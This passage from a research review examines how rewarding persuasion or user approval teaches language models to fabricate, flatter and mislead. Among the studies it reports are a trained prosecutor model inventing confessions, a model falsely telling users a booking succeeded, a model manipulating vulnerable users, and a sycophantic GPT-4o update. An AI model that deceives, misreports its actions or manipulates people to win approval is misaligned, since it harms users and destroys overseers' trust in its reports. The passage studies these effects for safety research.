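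Effects may be smaller outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that unpaid people may not sit through a long conversation full of statistics. A field experiment also found little effect on political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports effects on behaviour as well as opinion.

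*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) most directly challenges the accuracy finding. It tested whether people are less easily persuaded when a chatbot discloses that it is trying to persuade them. Its chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the British experiments, yet 95.7% of them scored above the threshold for accuracy. The paper suggests that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy. This would fit the crowding-out account, because a model with more reliable facts can make more claims before it runs out of them. But the study examined one model at one time, and did not compare it with a version optimized for persuasion. To find out whether that optimization still reduces accuracy, researchers would have to filter a newer model's drafts for persuasion and check its claims with and without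 the filter.

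## When the reward does not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion

In the British experiments, the reward model only chose among drafts and left the persuading model unchanged. Two other research groups trained models directly on an audience's reactions. Other language models served as the audience in both cases, which let the researchers run thousands of attempts at persuasion cheaply, but the results depend on how those models respond to false claims.

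### Training a prosecutor

Wei and colleagues also trained the model that played the prosecutor in their simulated Old Bailey trials. They used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing, all from 1674 to 1913. Each case came with a list of evidence that the prosecutor could see but the juror could not.

The list makes fabrication easier to identify than in an open debate, where a checker has to search for a study to find out whether it exists. Here, a named person, object, document, date or number counted as fabricated if the prosecutor presented it as part of the record and it was not there. Even far-fetched conclusions drawn from real evidence did not count. Distorting an item on the list counted separately, as misrepresentation.

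In each trial the prosecutor made three arguments of about 500 words. After each one the juror replied and gave its probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward was

final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only rewarded the model for laying out its reply correctly. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but no part of the reward depended on whether it was.

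The researchers trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for 100 steps. Against the stubborn juror, the smaller model's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 and the larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86. This juror starts at 0.1 and can move by at most 0.9, so both models ended up making the juror almost certain of guilt. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. For the smaller model, nearly every trial then contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with 73% after training against the neutral juror. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

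In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable had found under a bed in a back room. The trained 4-billion-parameter model relied mainly on the listed evidence in its first argument, and the juror's belief rose from 0.1 to 0.45. The juror objected that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. In its second argument, the model cited a note in Gutteridge's handwriting confessing to the theft and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list, and the case dates from before 1913, when surveillance video did not exist.

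The juror had little reason to doubt the note. The researchers had told it that the prosecutor might withhold evidence, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true".

These fabrications look like rewarded inaccuracy, because the invented note supplied a confession, which the real evidence could not. Lack of effort does not explain them well. The prompt already contained all the real evidence, so the model had nothing to look up, and describing an invented note takes about as many words as describing a real bed. The need for new material in each round may also have contributed.

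The models also fabricated more in two settings outside the courtroom task they were trained on. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with known features, such as a garage or a basement. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient using five statements about energy, some true and some false. The larger model's count of fabricated claims more than doubled.

A larger Qwen model both played the juror and identified the fabrications. Human annotators reviewed its judgments about fabrication in 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them. This is limited evidence of accuracy because the annotators saw the model's judgments instead of labeling the trials independently. The 30 trials also came only from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for dishonest strategies, not from the models trained on persuasion alone, which fabricated most. Still, errors in the audit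 are unlikely to explain a sixfold increase when the fabrications include signed confessions.

### Dishonest strategies and honest ones both paid

Wei and colleagues classed 31 of their 42 persuasion strategies as aligned (acceptable) and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones either distort the facts or coerce the listener. Belief coercion, for example, means dictating what the juror should conclude, as when the prosecutor announces that the probability of guilt is now over 90%.

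False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion had some of the strongest correlations with the juror's belief in guilt, and they also increased most during training. The covariance condition predicts this under mild optimization pressure, but the comparison is only approximate because the correlations were not measured on exactly the replies from which training began. In some trials, the researchers had instructed the models to use a single named strategy to get enough variety for the correlations.

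The juror also responded to some honest strategies, such as logical appeals and anchoring, which uses the first piece of information as a reference point for what follows. But the reward did not favor these over dishonest strategies. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could amplify whichever rewarded strategies were easiest to find.

Dishonest strategies might also grow faster because, under the covariance formula, a strategy that already appears in nearly every argument can hardly become more common. If the untrained models already used logic in most trials, training had more room to increase fabrication than the use of logic.

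### Does the model recognize its own fabrications?

A prosecutor who invents a note may know that it isn't on the list, or may have lost track of what is. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell them apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, after 50 steps and after 100 steps. At each stage, they asked the model whether each claim about the case was true.

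They asked the question in two ways. In the direct version, they asked the model outside any trial, giving it the case and the evidence list. In the other version, they replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with the question and the prompt required the prosecutor to answer truthfully. The model made an error if it accepted a fabricated claim as true.

The models made more errors when playing the prosecutor than when the researchers asked them directly. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize than earlier ones, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But on a fixed set of claims, models made more errors the longer they had trained, so training for persuasion seemed to make them worse at recognizing fabrications. The researchers infer that some of the fabrication was not deliberate.

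The decline may also have occurred because the model became more likely to answer "true" in general, which would produce more errors on this test because every claim in it was fabricated. Adding real items from the evidence list would show whether the model had lost the ability to tell real items from fabricated ones or had only become more likely to answer "true".

If the ability did decline, the economic theory is incomplete, because it assumes that a worker has fixed skills and chooses how much effort to put into each task. The Chinese factory workers who made more defects under a bonus presumably still knew how to pack a clock properly, and could have taken more care once the bonus ended. But if rewarding persuasion made a model less able to distinguish real evidence from invented evidence, as well as less inclined to, ending the reward would not by itself restore the ability.

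Training can let more false claims reach the audience by making a model worse at recognizing them or less likely to leave them out. Suppose a model recognizes a share s of the false claims it is about to make, and leaves out a share d of those it recognizes. The share that reaches the audience is then 1 − s·d. With s = 0.6 and d = 0.5, that share is 70%. If training halves s to 0.3, it rises to 85%. If training leaves s unchanged but reduces d to zero, every false claim reaches the audience, and raising s makes no difference.

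The theory of effort is about d, while the recognition test measures something closer to s. Two other observations suggest that d matters a lot. After the researchers gave models extra training in spotting fabrications, the models did so almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. And in one trial where the prompt listed the forbidden strategies, a model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then built its argument around a nonexistent letter.

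### Customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience in three markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods on Amazon, campaign speeches based on the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. In each case, the researchers prompted the model to stay faithful to the source.

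For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen or Llama model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gave their thoughts on both and chose one. The researchers used these reactions in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. They discarded the other message.
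- In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience had thought, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to write the messages that best-of-2 sampling would have selected. This pressure is mild because best-of-2 sampling can at most double the probability of any message, so by itself it can at most double the share of messages with a given fault.

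The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. The first table shows how often the audience preferred a trained model's message to the untrained model's, in percentage points above 50%.

| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | +2.4 | +5.4 |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5 | +3.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
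| Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | +4.9 | +2.4 |

GPT-4o checked the messages for five faults. The second table shows the share of messages with each fault and, in brackets, the relative change from the untrained model.

| Fault | Model | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
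| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
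| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Populism and unsafe encouragement are not questions of accuracy. The disinformation check flagged messages that introduced any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, so it measures one kind of fabrication. It caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. It would also have flagged a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, and it would have missed a false claim without a number.

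Eighteen of the 20 changes in the table are increases, but many are small in absolute terms. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation, for example, is from about 9 sales pitches in 1,024 to about 15. If we treat the pitches as independent, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and so could each of the rises in election disinformation. Qwen's rise on social media, from 17 posts to 41 or 49, is much too large to dismiss as chance. El and Zou's margins of error don't show which rises could be chance, because they come from repeating GPT-4o's check on the same messages, not from having the models write new ones.

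When a fault is this rare, the checker's errors may distort its measured rate. The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with human labels on 20 messages for each fault, ten with the fault and ten without, and it did well on most faults. But ten clean messages are too few to detect a false alarm rate of 1%, which would be enough to account for all the misrepresentation measured in the untrained Qwen.

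The paper's summary also makes success and inaccuracy look more closely linked than they were. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, both for Llama, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. In sales, Qwen had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation but gained almost nothing from training.

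### When disinformation fell

Llama's social media posts became more popular after training, while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback. Training with the same simulated audience had increased Qwen's disinformation, so the audience's taste alone did not determine whether disinformation rose or fell. Under the covariance condition, the change also depends on which other features accompany invented numbers in a model's drafts. Perhaps Llama tended to invent figures in its duller posts, and Qwen in its livelier ones. Scoring the same posts with and without the invented figures would test this.

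El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a different simulated audience. The first audience was a set of short biographies, including some of film characters. The second was a set of demographic profiles combining age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. On average, the gains in popularity were similar or larger with the second audience. Election disinformation did not change on average, whereas it had risen by 25% with the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales rose with both, by an average of 29% with the first and 18% with the second.

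On social media, Llama's disinformation fell again under both methods. Qwen's rose again with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%, but fell slightly with rejection fine-tuning. These measurements are noisy, though. The untrained models' instructions did not mention the audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments, but Llama's was 7.78% in the first and 5.86% in the second, a difference almost as large as the biggest fall after training.

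Thirty-eight human participants also compared sales pitches for 49 products. They preferred those of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it does not show that people rewarded falsehoods. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have misrepresented a product, too few to explain much of the preference.

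### What a simulated audience can show

Fabrication seems to have helped persuade a simulated juror, whereas telling a model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive to people in the British study. The two results are compatible. The British participants had not been told that everything they read was true, and the instruction to fabricate barely changed how much the model fabricated. Real statistics about public policy are also plentiful, so an invented one may add little, while an invented confession can decide a trial. But the results may also differ because language models and people are persuaded by different things.

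Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their view. They took 3,016 pairs of replies. Each pair held two replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. They then had eight language models play the poster and judge each reply separately.

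The models disagreed with the real posters on 41% to 46% of the replies, when guessing would give 50%. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.08 and 0.18. GPT-4o-mini, which played the audience in *Moloch's Bargain*, scored lowest. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a second human reader might not have been persuaded by the same replies as the poster. But individual taste doesn't explain all of it, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

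The models also weighed kinds of argument differently from the posters. Replies that used only emotion persuaded 42% of the posters and 24% of the models, though such replies were rare. Replies that combined emotion with appeals to credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, persuaded 43% of the posters and 49% of the models. People responded better to replies that introduced new content, while the models responded better to replies that stayed close to the original post. If models give too much weight to signs of credibility, a simulated juror may be too easily persuaded by an invented expert or document. Chen and colleagues did not test false claims, so this is an inference.

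The size of the shift also depends on the model being persuaded. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had DeepSeek-R1 argue with three other models and measured how far it moved them on a seven-point scale. The average shift ranged from 1.06 to 1.81 points across the three models after three rounds, and from 0.23 to 1.48 after a single message.

They also trained a small Llama model against one of these listeners, and it became more persuasive to the other two. It had therefore learned more than one model's quirks, but it may have learned quirks that language models share. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts, and their ratings indicated that the listener's views had shifted in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. Testing whether people's own views shifted in the same way would have provided stronger evidence.

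More elaborate simulations have not removed the problem. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave each simulated listener a hidden psychological profile, such as a resentment of pressure. They rewarded the persuader for changes in the listener's belief, for the listener's final decision and for good strategy, but not for truthfulness. The listener's instructions allowed "concrete evidence already at hand" to resolve a concern, but the listener could not check whether that evidence existed. The trained persuader won full agreement from 45% to 75% of listeners, depending on which model played them. The researchers did not test it on people.

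Simulations of this kind can show how a given reward affects what a model learns. If an audience is more persuaded when it hears false evidence, a model trained on that audience can learn to fabricate even when instructed to be honest. These simulations cannot show how often human audiences react that way, or how much training on human reactions would affect accuracy. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated information, which might reduce the harm. Researchers could test this by presenting the trained prosecutor's arguments to human jurors, with and without assuring them that all the evidence is true.

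Fabrication could still affect people even if they don't reward it themselves. Simulated listeners are much cheaper than human ones, so a company might train its sales model on them and then have it talk to customers. The model would probably keep whatever tactics had worked in the simulation, since the prosecutor models kept fabricating in settings they had not been trained in. El and Zou also expect some shoppers to use AI assistants to choose products for them, in which case the sales model would be persuading a language model after training too.

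## Approval from judges who cannot check the answer

The simulated juror could not see the evidence list, so an invented confession could persuade it as well as a genuine one. People who rate chatbots' answers are often in a similar position. A rater with three minutes and no search tool can judge whether an answer about heating bills is clear and confident, but not whether the study it cites exists. The approval signal then measures how correct the answer seems, which is in effect how well the answer persuades the rater that it is right.

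Suppose a share c of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve a share h of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

approval = c·h + (1 − c)·f

Suppose raters approve a fraction h of correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. Each extra percentage point of correctness then raises approval by h − f points. If raters can check the answers, h is near 1, f is near 0, and a model wins approval mainly by being right. If they can't check, they might approve 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a model that is right half the time gets 55% approval. If its wrong answers become more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, approval rises to 67.5%. To get the same increase by being right more often, the model would have to raise its correctness from 50% to about 92%.

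### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues work out how a bias among raters gets into a reward model. One of their prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and adds that the user thinks the answer is yes. Some replies agree with the user and others correct the mistake. If raters prefer a particular agreeing reply to a particular correction with probability P, a reward model of the usual kind fits that choice when

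reward of agreeing reply − reward of correction = log(P / (1 − P))

Only these mixed pairs can create a gap between the two groups, because comparing two agreeing replies gives no information about corrections. Shapira and colleagues average the right-hand side over all mixed pairs and call the result the bias statistic, B. If a single set of scores can explain the raters' choices, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, then agreeing replies receive an average reward exactly B higher than corrections do.

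A mild preference among raters can produce a large change in a model's behaviour. If raters choose the agreeing reply in 60% of every kind of mixed pair, the gap B is 0.41. The ideal optimized policy then raises the share of agreeing replies from 20% to 27% when t = 1/β is 1, and to 46% when t is 3.

However, counting how often agreement wins can be misleading. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so plainly wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the mixed pairs, yet B is −0.09 because the few large losses outweigh the many small wins. Weak optimization would then make agreement less common.

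Real choices may not fit any set of scores. Raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such cases Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the second term is 0.22, so a bias of 0.41 still guarantees a gap of at least 0.18.

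Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might lean towards agreement. A supportive answer may feel better even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may share the user's misconception and mark the correction as wrong. The second should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so they conjecture, without testing it, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does.

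### How often the reward favours agreement

Agreeing replies scored higher on about 30–40% of prompts, and this share hardly varied among the three reward models that Shapira and colleagues used. The models were all public and trained on human comparisons, and they ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

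Not every prompt involved a factual mistake. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, where agreeing does little harm.

Shapira and colleagues showed that the gap predicts the direction of change under best-of-N. They also compared a public Llama 3 model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and the second was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This fits the theory but supports it less than the best-of-N test does, because it compares only one pair of models, whose training the researchers did not control.

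### Early experiments with human raters

Researchers suspected that raters encourage sycophancy before this theory existed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

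To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, and the researchers fitted a regression to predict from these labels which answer the rater had chosen. The regression was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs and answers that were truthful, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. GPT-4 may also have labelled some answers truthful because they looked truthful, in which case the regression overstates how much raters rewarded the truth.

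A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions to test whether judges prefer corrections to answers that agree with the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a well-written agreeing answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also tended to choose explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 drafts for its high reward, so these answers were unusually persuasive. Claude 2's ratings are only a rough guide to what people find hard.

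Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. In one test, users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the researchers counted how often the assistant repeated the mistake. It did so less often when they chose the best of up to 32 drafts, but more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts. Under the covariance condition, either difference alone could reverse the effect.

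Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness and approval separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but hardly had time to read it. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

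The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built from ratings of similar arguments and one from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they imitated a hurried reviewer by basing the reward only on whether a program passed its two easiest tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

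| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first set-up, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Before training, the model already fabricated evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it invented convincing statistics, argued more consistently and hid its fallacies better. In the approval formula, f rose while c, the share of correct answers, hardly changed, so raters' beliefs became less accurate even though the answers did not.

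The result is now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. For example, about 35% of the programming prompts lost part of their text before reaching the model. A model that can't see what it needs to answer correctly may be able to gain reward only by sounding right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran one set-up, the questions with the general reward model. The misleading behaviour disappeared when they used a newer Llama model and made the set-up more realistic, and correctness improved greatly when they also fixed the bugs.

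Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded true correctness. Correctness improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often, so at least some of their training could teach a model to be right. But the critics' corrected run is better evidence about ordinary training than the original. The critics do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that this incentive matters most when the model cannot easily earn approval by being correct.

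### Feedback from users

Lying did earn better ratings in an earlier experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes how they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error. Over training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip by mentioning the weather.

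Real customers would eventually discover the missing ticket, but only after giving their rating. In other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft, and to agree with extreme political views. When the researchers gave it a hidden space for reasoning, they found some apparently strategic manipulation, but more often its reasoning had become distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded.

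The model could also treat users differently. In conversations modelled on therapy, the researchers made as few as 2% of users easy to manipulate and gave them recognizable traits, such as dependence on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while advising the others properly. Because optimization works on each prompt separately, honest feedback from 98% of users does not protect the rest if the model can tell them apart. The average rate of harmful behaviour across all users would rise by at most two percentage points, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase.

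The experiment shows that a safety-trained model can learn within a few rounds of training to exploit users who reward bad behaviour. It cannot measure how many real users do this, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in these settings.

In a milder case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

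Adding users' ratings to a model's reward can make the combined reward favour agreeing with a false belief, even if the existing reward still favours correcting it as much as before. Suppose the existing reward scores correction one point above agreement, while users' ratings score agreement two points above correction. If users' ratings make up 20% of the combined reward, correction leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.2.

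OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model generally did well on standard evaluations, and users in small trials liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead based on the user trials. Those trials used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same thing as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing its faults. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

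In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was more cautious about causes in its longer account, where it called its diagnosis an early assessment and listed several changes that may have contributed. That account includes no measurements of accuracy. The episode is good evidence that a developer can add an approval signal, see approval rise and miss the harm, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings alone were responsible.

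### Warmth, and truths that mislead

If people approve of friendly chatbots, a developer may train for friendliness directly, which can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, and the increase was larger when users expressed vulnerability. Announcing the results, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

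The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes the instructions used to rewrite training answers in a warmer style. They called for empathy, reassurance and informal language, but also told the rewriter to keep all factual details unchanged. If the rewriter obeyed, the training examples were as accurate as the originals and did not favour errors. The loss of reliability therefore resembles crowding out through KL distance. In the human writing from which models learn, people who are comforting someone may often avoid correcting them, so a model trained to be warmer also becomes more likely to agree unless something prevents it. The experiment involved no raters, so it shows what can happen when a developer trains for a likeable trait but does not measure how strongly approval would push a model towards that trait.

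Counting false claims misses some of the harm. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to their truth, and examines four forms: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Across tests that included 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants, training on human feedback made this behavior significantly worse. Asking models to reason step by step also increased empty rhetoric and paltering. A model can palter, or hedge until it has said almost nothing, without making a false claim, so even raters who check every statement might approve the answer.

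### When preference training improves accuracy

All this seems to conflict with the common experience that training on human preferences often makes models more accurate. Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment produced large gains in correctness. Some of the sycophancy in finished models was also present before preference training.

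*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The table shows the rates of three kinds of sycophancy immediately before and after preference training.

| Kind of sycophancy | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
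| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Four of the nine rates rose, by 4.2 points on average, and four fell, so the average increase across all nine was only about 0.3 points. In the first row, which covers mathematical and medical questions with right answers, two of the three models improved. The largest increase in OLMo's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, so checking answers in one domain evidently did not limit agreement in another.

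These figures do not fully rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the training material in the earlier stage came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training, and the smaller models may have inherited sycophancy from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this. But their results do show that preference training does not always make models more sycophantic.

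The covariance condition never implied such a rule. Suppose raters notice an error with probability v and then mark the answer down by k points. An error they miss gains g points, because it is more striking or agreeable than the truth. On average, a false answer then scores

(1 − v)·g − v·k

points more than a true one. Under weak optimization, accuracy rises if v is greater than g/(g + k) and falls if it is smaller. With g = 0.5 and k = 2, raters need to catch only 20% of errors for the truth to come out ahead. Ordinary raters probably manage that on many everyday questions, which would explain why preference training can raise average accuracy. The same raters may catch far fewer errors in a long argument about energy policy, and accuracy could fall there while the average improved.

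Even raters who notice an error may not mind it, in which case k is small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three sets of human comparisons. For each set, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. They also separated users' valid claims, where agreement is appropriate, from invalid ones.

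| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

Anthropic's crowdworkers, whose choices Sharma and colleagues had also studied, favoured agreement mostly where the user was right. Part of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for correct answers, which agree with users who are right. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. They vote on answers to their own prompts, which is the situation Shapira and colleagues' conjecture concerns. The three groups also differed in their instructions and in the answers they saw, so the comparison is not a clean test. Community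 Alignment, for instance, recruited people in five countries specifically to study differences in values.

Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that led a language model judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. With randomly chosen values, the difference was sometimes an increase and sometimes a decrease. A judge may detect that the user is wrong and still give the kinder answer a higher score because its instructions reward kindness.

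## Rewarding accuracy alongside persuasion

The trained prosecutors and sales models earned reward for persuading an audience but not for being accurate. A principal who wants both can reward each separately, an approach called balanced measurement.

### The theory of a second measure

In the earlier example, an agent that cared somewhat about accuracy (m = 1) stopped working on it once the reward for persuasion reached 2, because the two tasks were substitutes (γ = 0.5). Suppose the principal can now measure accuracy and adds a reward of α2 for each unit of effort on it. The agent's gain from a unit of accuracy rises from m to m + α2, and its efforts become

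e1 = (α1 − γ(m + α2)) / (1 − γ²)

e2 = (m + α2 − γα1) / (1 − γ²)

| Accuracy reward α2 (with α1 = 2) | Persuasion effort | Accuracy effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

The second reward restores effort on accuracy. It also reduces effort on persuasion, even though the persuasion reward is unchanged, so a principal should expect to lose some persuasiveness. If each unit of either effort is worth 2 to the principal and the agent doesn't mind risk, the best reward for each task is 2, its full value. This produces a joint surplus of 4.67. When the principal can't measure accuracy, its best option is to halve the persuasion reward to 1, which produces a joint surplus of only 2.67.

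The balance between the rewards matters most when the agent can shift its attention freely between tasks, so that the burden of the work depends only on total effort. If a unit of effort earns a reward of 1 for persuasion and 0.9 for accuracy, the agent puts everything into persuasion. It will divide its effort only if an extra unit earns the same reward on either task. Economists call this the equal compensation principle. It also explains why the homeowner in the remodelling example should pay a fixed wage. The homeowner can't pay a bonus for courtesy, and a bonus for punctuality alone would draw effort away from courtesy.

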